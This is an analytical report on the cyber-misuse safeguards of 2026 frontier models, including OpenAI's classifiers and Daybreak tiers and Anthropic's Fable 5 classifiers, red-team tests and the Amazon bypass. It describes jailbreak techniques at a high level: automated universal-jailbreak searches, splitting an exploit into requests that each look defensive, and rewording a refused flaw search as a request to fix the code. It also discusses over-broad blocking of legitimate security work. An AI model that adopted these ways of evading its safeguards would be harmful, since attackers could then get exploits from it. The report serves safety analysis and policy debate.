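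OpenAI responded by blocking much more activity. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that Sol's cyber safeguards stopped roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Much of what they blocked may have been harmless. OpenAI acknowledged the friction for ordinary users and let them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

Sol and Terra also gained activation classifiers, which work on the same principle as Anthropic's probes. If the model's internal signals suggest harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. On a deliberately difficult set of cases, the whole monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity, compared with 94.8% for biology. The gap fits earlier evidence that cyber misuse is harder to separate from everyday work.

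To find universal jailbreaks before attackers did, OpenAI ran automated searches that used the equivalent of about 80 years of computing on one A100, a common AI chip. It then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak tax was under 1%. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10% of tasks, then on none after OpenAI added further protections.

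Human experts at UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of their testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours, although OpenAI repaired the safeguards over several rounds in response to their findings. Some of the jailbreaks let the model complete long tasks in finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without reducing its abilities. The testers had considerable help, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the monitor's reasoning and live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. Even so, their repeated success makes it less likely that finding the GPT-5.5 jailbreak in six hours was luck.

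OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI said it had mitigated all their findings before launch.

### Daybreak and the cost to defenders

Stricter blocking made the access scheme more important. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models. In August OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme for defenders, with two tiers that both require approval. Daybreak Blue gives access to general models such as Sol without the system-level cyber blocks, although the models can still refuse requests. Daybreak Red gives access to specialised models for advanced vulnerability research and security testing.

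GPT-5.6-Cyber was the first new model in the Red tier. Unlike GPT-5.5-Cyber, it was trained to be better at some cyber tasks as well as more willing to do them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often models complete advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains or bypassing logins. Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%. OpenAI used the new model to find more than 400 privilege-escalation vulnerabilities in the kernel of a popular operating system.

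OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical-rated model, in September and is extending Daybreak access to it in phases. The table uses figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to show how much Daybreak Blue changes what Sol and Astra will do.

| Requests completed | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
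| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

An engineer outside the programme will therefore almost never get a proof of concept from Astra, even to check their own repair. For users inside it, the safeguards rely heavily on OpenAI vetting people well and on those people keeping their accounts secure. OpenAI lists stolen trusted accounts among the threats it plans for. From September it required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, physical devices that make an account much harder to steal.

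### Astra's stronger refusals

With Astra, OpenAI put more of the protection into the model itself. Before the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Such comparisons can favour the newer model, and the Astra system card notes that the fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from automated attackers instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models did worse. To check that Astra had learned to do more than recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adapted over several turns.

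OpenAI also retested cyber jailbreaks reported in earlier models. None produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how far a model can get in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. New automated searches did find jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Those criteria had changed since GPT-5.6, when testers first looked for a technique that produced prohibited output on several examples. For Astra, a jailbreak had to unblock behaviour that the policy forbids, and OpenAI then used ExploitBench to measure how much of the model's ability remained. This approach is closer to what matters to an attacker, but it makes the number of jailbreaks found hard to compare with earlier counts. The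 card's safeguards section also reports no jailbreak test by UK AISI, which had broken the cyber safeguards of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The evidence that Astra is harder to jailbreak therefore comes mainly from tests by OpenAI and private firms working with it.

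## The cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to anyone and had safeguards that block much cybersecurity work. Claude Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and was available only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable 5 therefore still has the ability to attack software, and a broad enough jailbreak would make it close to Mythos 5.

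### Why Anthropic had held the model back

Since April, Anthropic had offered this level of ability only through Claude Mythos Preview, and only to selected defenders. Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws on its own, and Anthropic at first considered it too dangerous to release, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). The company hoped to give everyone access once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that this took less than three months. In the final month, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the problem.

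In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, the new model outperformed Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model then available to the public.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| Finding a flaw that crashes a program | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
| Building a working Firefox exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

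Opus 4.8 was fairly close at locating flaws but far behind at turning them into attacks. The Firefox test used a stripped-down copy of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections, so the 88.4% result overstates how well Mythos 5 could attack an ordinary user's browser. All three models faced the same conditions, though, and the gap between them is large.

UK AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 and found it about as capable as Mythos Preview. It completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. No model the institute had tested, including Mythos 5, completed a newer simulation that adds basic defences such as antivirus software.

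Despite these results, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of the two cyber tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules. The lower tier is for models that help with known techniques but still depend on people to complete a large operation. A model in the upper tier can run whole operations by itself and invent new ways to attack. Anthropic added the extra safeguards anyway because the scores were so high.

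### Four categories of request

Fable 5's cyber safeguards use the two-stage design of the later constitutional classifiers. After Fable 5 returned to service in July, Anthropic published the list of activities the classifiers are meant to recognise, sorted into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Reason for the line | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems; hiding malware from antivirus software | Helps attackers far more than defenders | Block all |
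| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts); writing exploits; gaining higher privileges on a system | Part of normal security work, but designed to imitate an attack | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can find | Used more for defence than for attack | Allow many, block a large fraction |
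| Benign use | Debugging; installing patches; analysing how a piece of malware works | Improves security with little or no chance of abuse | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The prohibited category includes some tasks that defenders do regularly, such as testing whether an intruder could evade their monitoring. Anthropic blocks these tasks because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm.

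Fable 5 blocks both of the first two categories, so the line between them matters less for it than for Mythos-style access. A classifier can't verify who is running a penetration test or whether it is authorized, so Fable 5 refuses professionals as well as criminals. Anthropic directed professionals to Opus 4.8 instead, with fewer restrictions for those who passed its Cyber Verification Program.

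The list also leaves out online fraud, cheating in games and automated captcha solving, which fall under other classifiers or none. Anthropic does not count getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model, as a cyber jailbreak, because the company publishes those instructions itself.

### A rule that depends on other models

Finding vulnerabilities falls into two of the four categories. It counts as low-risk if other widely available models or tools can already find the flaw, and as high-risk if they can't. Anthropic reasons that when many models can find a flaw, attackers can too, so blocking Fable 5 mostly deprives defenders of the chance to fix it. If only Fable 5 could find the flaw, its answer might give an attacker new information. The safeguards block automated exploit writing in either case.

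This follows the idea of capability gain closely, but it is hard to apply to a single request. A request to find security flaws in 5,000 lines of code looks the same whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a top expert would notice. A classifier that also reads the answer can identify which flaw the model found, but it still has to estimate whether some other model would have found it.

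Which flaws count as high-risk also changes over time. Every time a company releases a stronger public model, more flaws can be found elsewhere and move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one. A classifier trained in May could still be blocking things in September that the rule no longer covers.

### The price of a wider safety margin

Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any earlier model. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company said it had prioritized robustness and broad coverage so that it could launch sooner, and that it planned to make the classifiers more precise later.

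A stricter setting has drawbacks. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 cyber-related requests, 200 of them harmful, and the developer can choose between two settings.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 95% | 99% |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 2 |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 0.1% | 1% |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
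| Harmful share of everything blocked | 16% | 2% |

The stricter setting stops eight more harmful requests and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones. If $H$ is the average damage from a missed harmful request and $c$ is the cost of blocking a harmless one, the stricter setting is worthwhile when

$$8H > 9{,}000\,c, \quad \text{or} \quad H > 1{,}125\,c.$$

The result of this calculation depends on what kinds of requests make up the 200. $H$ is probably far more than 1,125 times the annoyance of one refusal for a request to build ransomware, but it may be close to zero for a request to find a routine flaw that any scanner would detect. In that case, the extra blocking achieves almost nothing.

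The catch rate also overstates the protection if attackers can keep trying. If attempts were independent, someone who sent 20 versions of a harmful request would have a 64% chance of getting at least one past the looser setting and an 18% chance with the stricter one. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from each block. A developer therefore needs some way to notice the blocked attempts.

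### Fallback to Opus 4.8 and 30 days of records

When a classifier blocks a request in one of Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user sees a notice. Developers who use Anthropic's API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted in to the same fallback. The fallback makes each false positive less harmful, since a user with an innocent question still gets a good answer. In the terms of the example, it lowers $c$, which makes a wide margin easier to justify.

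The fallback to Opus 4.8 also limits what the block achieves. CyberScoop, a security news site, observed that Fable 5 still gives people impressive, though not unique, dual-use help when its cyber answers come from Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 has its own, weaker safeguards. Anthropic claims only that Fable 5 gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get from Opus 4.8. In one exploit-building test, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, which supports the claim. But the flag came after 27 turns on average, so Fable 5 had usually done some of the early work itself.

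Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average also covers the biology and other new classifiers, and people who work in security would see far more fallbacks. Three days after the launch, Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that many users had complained about over-broad blocking.

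The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the safeguards overeager and was annoyed that users couldn't ask Fable 5 about its own model card. But Mowshowitz also argued that Anthropic was never going to offer the public Mythos 5, so the realistic alternative to being sent 5% of the time to Opus 4.8 was being sent there all the time. That is a good reply to people who wanted no safeguards, but it is less convincing against someone who thinks Anthropic could have waited a few weeks and launched with better classifiers.

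Anthropic also began keeping records of all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services. Staff can use the records to find attacks spread over many conversations and to study new jailbreaks and false positives. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Anthropic said the policy hurt it commercially because some business customers do not want a supplier to keep their data at all.

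### Testing before the launch

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be unbreakable. Its June statement described the aim as making jailbreaks "either narrow" or, if universal, very expensive to produce, and relying on monitoring to catch the rest. In cybersecurity, though, even a narrow jailbreak can be enough for a serious attack.

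For the tests, Anthropic wrote offensive tasks, such as exploiting a known flaw, building ransomware or taking over a target computer. It chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

The largest test was a public bug bounty run with Gray Swan, a company that organises attacks on AI systems. It drew about 100,000 attempts and, by Anthropic's estimate, around 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two attempts succeeded on single tasks, both among the simpler ones. Participants were attacking Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, although the launch announcement presented these hours as a test of Fable 5's classifiers. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

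Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours is compatible with a true rate of about one per 330 hours, by the same calculation as for the constitutional classifiers. The participants also worked under restrictions that a criminal would not face. They could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block.

Anthropic's internal attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training. It could take up to 400 turns, rewind whenever it was blocked, and split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8 with their normal safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5. This is probably the most informative of the company's results, because the same attacker was used on all three systems. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic thought this explained the 5% better than any serious weakness did.

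Several outside firms also took part, mostly testing the Opus 4.8 stand-in.

- Trajectory Labs found a way to make it exploit a vulnerability in Firefox, using custom software and many repetitions. Adapting the method to the launch version of the safeguards took five days. The firm then spent about five more days on an automated technique called Boundary Point Jailbreaking and found no universal jailbreak, though it got some single answers.
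- 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware written, without success.
- ALICE could not complete any task, but found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently.
- An unnamed partner tried 30 published jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers to single questions. Defenders can prepare for published jailbreaks, so this rules out little more than casual misuse.

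The Firefox result fits Anthropic's aim, since the jailbreak was narrow and took days of specialist work. But Opus 4.8 rarely completes a Firefox exploit even with its safeguards off, while the model behind Fable 5 completed one in nearly nine out of ten attempts. Testing on Opus 4.8 therefore shows how well the filters work but understates what an attacker would gain by bypassing them on Fable 5.

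### UK AISI's early progress

UK AISI had only a short time before release to test the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single offensive cyber questions, such as ones about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About two days later, they had extended it to agentic work, where Fable 5 sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They could not yet get it to complete long tasks reliably, and were modifying the attack to try to achieve this.

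The launch announcement summarised this as progress towards a universal jailbreak. The institute's statement, which Anthropic printed in the system card, does not use the word "universal". The institute called the results interim and warned against comparing the hours with those for other models, because the testers had to adapt their methods to long tasks.

That warning rules out a direct comparison with the six hours for GPT-5.5, but the jailbreaks also differed in scope. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious query OpenAI supplied, and in agentic settings. The early Fable 5 jailbreak worked on a fairly broad range of questions but was unreliable across long tasks. Whether it counts as universal depends on whether the definition requires reliability on long tasks as well as breadth across questions. At launch, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets someone use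 the model as if it had no safeguards. The institute did not have a jailbreak that met this strict standard in June, though a test made up only of single questions might have counted the one it had.

It is unclear whether anyone has since found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. On 30 June Anthropic stated that nobody had, though experts were still looking. By 1 September its wording had changed, and its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for either model. The card's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to use on a highly capable model. A universal jailbreak that experts took months to find and kept secret might not qualify. The September statement could therefore be true even if UK AISI found a universal jailbreak over the summer, and the card's account of jailbreak testing includes no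 results from the institute.

### Changes in Fable 5.1

After a report by Amazon researchers, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, blocks much less defensive programming than Fable 5 did, but still more than Opus 5, the newer public model in the tier below.

The most important change was to the rule on finding vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search for them in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but blocks searches in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship it. Defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the binary. A classifier can also tell from the request whether it involves source code or a binary, without estimating what other models could find.

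The new line has an obvious gap, since attackers can search open-source software too. But blocking that search on Fable 5.1 would not have achieved much by September, because Opus 5 was about as good at finding flaws. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 found a crashing flaw in 79.4% of programs, and Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of the same model as Fable 5.1, found one in 78.7%. Mythos 5.1 was still much better at building exploits, producing a working Firefox exploit in 98.0% of attempts, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. Fable 5.1 continued to block exploit-writing and sent flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 5.

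Outside testers at Trajectory Labs still found a way to use Fable 5.1 for parts of an attack. They spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for known flaws. In ten sessions, they split the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as writing a fix and a test to check it, and never told Fable 5.1 the goal. Four of the ten sessions produced a working exploit, with a second, weaker model supplying the decisive steps. Anthropic noted that its policy allows all the requests made to Fable 5.1, and expected weaker models to manage the same work on their own. If so, Fable 5.1 added almost no capability. The method is harder to dismiss, because a classifier that checks only one conversation can't block a plan which that conversation doesn't reveal.

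Anthropic also gives defenders limited use of the stronger model, Mythos 5.1, through Claude Security, a product for business customers. The product only scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Because the product restricts the task, Anthropic has less need to judge each prompt.

### Fable 5.2 and the cryptography pledge

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on Fable, the public version. In June, access to Mythos was limited to Glasswing partners, but organisations doing defensive security work can now apply for it through an expanded Cyber Verification Program. More of the protection therefore depends on vetting, as it does at OpenAI.

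On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies pledged to add safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks of this kind. Anthropic's July list put testing cryptographic protocols for research in the low-risk category, along with scanning public websites, but requests that could help develop such attacks may soon need their own category. Checking a protocol for weaknesses and looking for a way to break it start with much the same mathematics, so the companies will find it difficult to carry out the pledge without blocking some of the researchers who make those protocols safer.

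## The Amazon report on Fable 5: narrow bypass or serious breach

Within about two days of Fable 5's launch on 9 June 2026, researchers at Amazon found that they could get the model to do security work it had just refused by rewording the request. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told US officials. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for almost three weeks. Whether the finding deserved that response depends on how much the bypass would help an attacker, and the people who had seen the evidence disagreed about that.

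### What the researchers did

The fullest public account comes from Katie Moussouris, whose company, Luta Security, helps organisations handle vulnerability reports. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers used open-source software with flaws already listed in CVE, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and new code in which they had planted flaws themselves. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and Fable 5 did. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the fixes work.

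Using both kinds of code was sensible. A model may have read about a catalogued flaw during training, so it could find that flaw partly from memory. Nobody had written about the planted flaws, so the model had to find those by reading the code. Neither kind of code shows whether the model could find an unknown flaw in software that people use, and Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the paper discussed no such flaws (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

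The test scripts caused much of the later confusion. To check a repair, an engineer tries whatever used to trigger the flaw and confirms that it no longer works. For the online shop whose server failed to check who was asking for an order, the test would request another customer's order and pass if the server refused. The same script would retrieve the order from a shop that hasn't made the repair, so a patch test can be very close to a proof of concept.

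This may explain why people described the output so differently, even though they could all be describing the same few scripts. In her article, Moussouris mentions only scripts for testing patches, though she told the Washington Examiner that people could turn such scripts into proof-of-concept code. Anthropic reported that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, that Amazon was mainly worried about Fable 5 writing proofs of concept.

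### Three accounts of an unpublished report

Amazon has not published the report and would not confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had tested the model. Public information about the report comes from Anthropic, Moussouris and government officials.

Anthropic has read the report and worked through it with Amazon and the government. Two of its products were also offline, and it had a strong interest in making the finding look minor.

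Moussouris is well qualified to judge the paper. She created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and she sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the export controls. She said Anthropic was not paying her, in an Atlantic article quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). But Anthropic chose her and showed her the paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. No other independent reader has publicly confirmed her account.

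Some of the attacks on Moussouris had nothing to do with the paper. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that an unnamed source complained that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". The security blog flyingpenguin made a more relevant objection in *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*. It pointed out that in April she had contributed to a paper that called AI-driven attacks the new baseline, but in June she signed a letter that treated what Fable 5 had done as ordinary defensive work. The two positions are easier to reconcile than the blog suggests, because someone can believe that AI is transforming attacks and still think this technique showed very little of that.

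Most of the officials spoke anonymously, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, commented under his own name. He wrote on X that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government had jailbroken the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Officials may know more than Anthropic or Moussouris, because the government also ran its own tests, but it has not released the results.

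### The same flaws on other models

Anthropic's main evidence comes from checking whether other models could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report and whether they could write the one exploit demonstration. The table shows the models Anthropic named.

| Models | Found the same flaws | Wrote the same exploit demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 | Not stated | Yes |

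One of these models, Haiku 4.5, is small, so the exploit demonstration can't have needed anything close to Mythos-level skill. Another, Kimi K2.7, is a Chinese model that anyone can download, so no government order could take it away from attackers. If the comparison is accurate, the capability gain $G$ was zero for everything in the report.

Anthropic did not publish the prompts, the number of attempts or how much guidance each model received. A weak model that is told where to look can match a strong one without that guidance, and "could produce" might mean on the first try or once in fifty tries.

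Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. They wrote that others could reproduce the findings on GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The signatories use these tools every day, so their view of what the tools can do should count for a lot. But the letter adds little independent evidence about the contents of the report, since Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper when they signed.

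The comparison also does not show how the other models came to write the exploit demonstration. On 12 June Anthropic said that other public models found the flaws without any bypass, but it has not said the same about the demonstration. In OpenAI's own example from May, GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards declined to write a proof of concept for a known flaw. If GPT-5.5 wrote this one in response to a plain request, the output was available without a bypass. If Anthropic had to ask for a repair first, as Amazon did, the technique also got past OpenAI's safeguards.

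### How narrow was it?

On the day of the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued to officials that the bypass was specific and did not risk a broader jailbreak that would let people use the model without guardrails. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* that the officials were not persuaded.

Amodei was probably right about the range of tasks. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris described the technique producing ransomware, breaking into a network or carrying out a long attack. Its breadth $B$, as defined earlier, would be small over a varied set of harmful requests.

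The technique may work on many programs, although Anthropic's description makes it sound tied to one. Anthropic described it as asking the model to read "a specific codebase" and fix any flaws, but a user can make the same request about any code. If the technique works generally, an attacker could use it to look for flaws in any open-source program, and finding a flaw is the first step in many attacks.

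Anthropic also placed the behaviour within Fable 5's safety margin. That classification fits the search for flaws, which Anthropic's rule treats as low-risk when other models can find the same flaws. It fits the exploit demonstration less well, because the rule has no such exception for writing exploits. Anthropic could reply that the code was a patch test, but then its classifiers would have to distinguish patch tests from exploits, which can be almost identical.

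Anthropic called the case "borderline", which seems fair. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company's representatives went further in calls with officials and said the bypass did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. That claim is hard to accept, because the safeguards stopped a request to find security problems and then let the model find them when the researchers reworded the request. The consequences may have been trivial in this instance, but a filter that depends so much on wording isn't doing what its designers intended.

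### Moussouris's case that it was ordinary defence

Moussouris rejected the word "jailbreak" and called the technique "Defense Oriented Prompting" in a post quoted in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026). She argued that finding, fixing and testing are parts of one job that defenders do every day, since a model can't repair a flaw without finding it and a careful engineer won't trust the repair without a test. A safeguard that reliably stopped the Amazon technique would also stop people repairing their own software, so in her view the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". Willison agreed, adding that security flaws are the most important kind of bug for a coding model to fix.

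She is right that the steps are hard to separate. But as Kahn pointed out, Fable 5 had to find the vulnerabilities to fix them, so an attacker could use the same process to find them.

Moussouris's argument therefore shows that blocking the technique has downsides, but not that allowing it is safe. To conclude that it is safe, one must also believe that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, or that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. She believes both. She expects foreign and freely downloadable models to match Fable and Mythos within months, and thinks defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. The second belief is plausible for organisations that patch quickly, but less so for a hospital whose software has not been updated in three years.

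Under the usual definition, the technique was a jailbreak. Moussouris herself told the Washington Examiner that the researchers "were trying to bypass the Fable guardrails". Her main objection is that the guardrails should never have covered this kind of request. Anthropic later largely adopted that position, since Fable 5.1 allows the kind of source-code review that Amazon's researchers first requested and were denied.

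### What the officials' "proof" was proof of

A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and that officials felt they had "proof". *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that when Anthropic argued that other models could do the same things, officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Accounts of what it had unlocked varied considerably.

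Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gave the most alarming account. Administration officials said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, which would have been a serious breach. In a milder account, Axios's sources said Amazon had reached "portions" of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat.

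The people known to have read the report describe nothing that resembles the full version. Kahn noted that the technique, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock Mythos's most potent ability, finding several flaws and chaining them into an attack on its own. The other five companies may have brought different evidence. Axios reported that at least five of them had called officials, but not what they said, while Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

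The NSA reached a somewhat different conclusion. It told the White House that it believed Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). This is quite believable, given UK AISI's progress before the launch and Anthropic's own expectation that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. But even if skilled specialists can remove the guardrails, it doesn't follow that Amazon's technique does. The public record does not show whether the NSA reproduced Amazon's result, extended it to something worse, or inferred from it what a capable adversary could do.

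The officials' position is easier to defend if they were mainly concerned about future jailbreaks. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reported that the Amazon report had convinced them that jailbreaks exposing Fable 5's dangerous abilities were imminent. On this reading, the report's modest contents matter less because it served as a warning sign. But a warning sign is much weaker than proof, and the same reasoning would apply to any model whose safeguards experts can defeat, including GPT-5.5, whose cyber safeguards UK AISI had broken in six hours.

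### One replication, two conclusions

Anthropic and the signatories of the open letter concluded from the comparison that Fable 5 added no danger. An attacker who lost access to it could use Kimi to find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration, while defenders lost their best tool.

The same comparison could increase the worries of someone already concerned about AI and hacking, since it means eight more models can write the same exploit. Jassy may have been such a person. When he told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak, he also stressed his concern about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies, according to people who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. The same article has a more disturbing example than anything Moussouris or Anthropic described. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, said he had used a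 weaker Claude model in a demonstration to "completely ransomware a machine".

The disagreement is about the baseline. Capability gain ($G$) is measured against the best free alternative, so it is zero both when the output is harmless and when it is dangerous but already available to everybody. A jailbroken model that wrote excellent ransomware would have $G = 0$ if a free model wrote ransomware just as well. Replicating the output with another model therefore can't settle whether it is dangerous, and people have to judge that separately. A handful of minor, mostly catalogued flaws seems closer to the harmless case.

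Anthropic's comparison is a good argument against restricting one company alone, because there is no reason to restrict harmless output, and removing one source of dangerous output achieves little if it is widely available elsewhere. An administration official justified treating Anthropic differently by telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. The official was comparing what the models could do at their best, whereas Anthropic was comparing what they had done with Amazon's examples, which were too easy to show that difference.

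### Why easy examples prove little

Haiku 4.5 can write the exploit demonstration in the Amazon report, which shows that the report contained nothing special. But the demonstration is too easy to show what Fable 5 would produce if someone used the same technique on harder code, just as a primary school arithmetic test is too easy to distinguish a mathematics professor from a schoolchild who also gets full marks.

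In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by about 18 percentage points at finding flaws that crash a program and by almost 80 at building Firefox exploits. An attacker would gain that much only if asking for a repair unlocked all of Fable 5's ability, and nobody has shown publicly that the technique comes close to doing that.

The number of examples also matters, and Anthropic mentioned only "a small number" of vulnerabilities. If there were ten and another model matched Fable 5 on all of them, that model could still miss about a quarter of similar flaws, because a model that misses 26% of them has a 5% chance of getting ten right in a row. The ten matches would provide hardly any information about harder kinds of flaws.

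The technique might not have worked as well on harder code. Fable 5's classifiers check the answer as well as the request, so they may have let these repairs through because the flaws were routine. A repair that exposed a subtle flaw in a widely used program might have triggered them. Amazon's researchers also had to do part of the work by hand to get usable scripts, which would probably take more skill for a complicated flaw. These are guesses, though, and the classifiers had just behaved unexpectedly.

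A fairly simple, direct test would be to collect 100 programs with flaws that Mythos 5 finds and no public model does, then ask Fable 5 to repair them with its classifiers on. If it repaired none, Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no unique abilities would hold well beyond Amazon's examples. But if it repaired 60, the officials would have had good grounds for concern, even though every output in the original report was harmless. Anthropic or the government may have run a similar test in June, since both tested the model extensively, but neither has published such results.

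### The new classifier

According to Herrera and Nolan, Sacks wrote that the administration considered the issue serious but thought it "should be easily resolved". Moussouris thought it couldn't be resolved without harming defence. Anthropic produced a fix in under three weeks, though it had some drawbacks for ordinary programmers.

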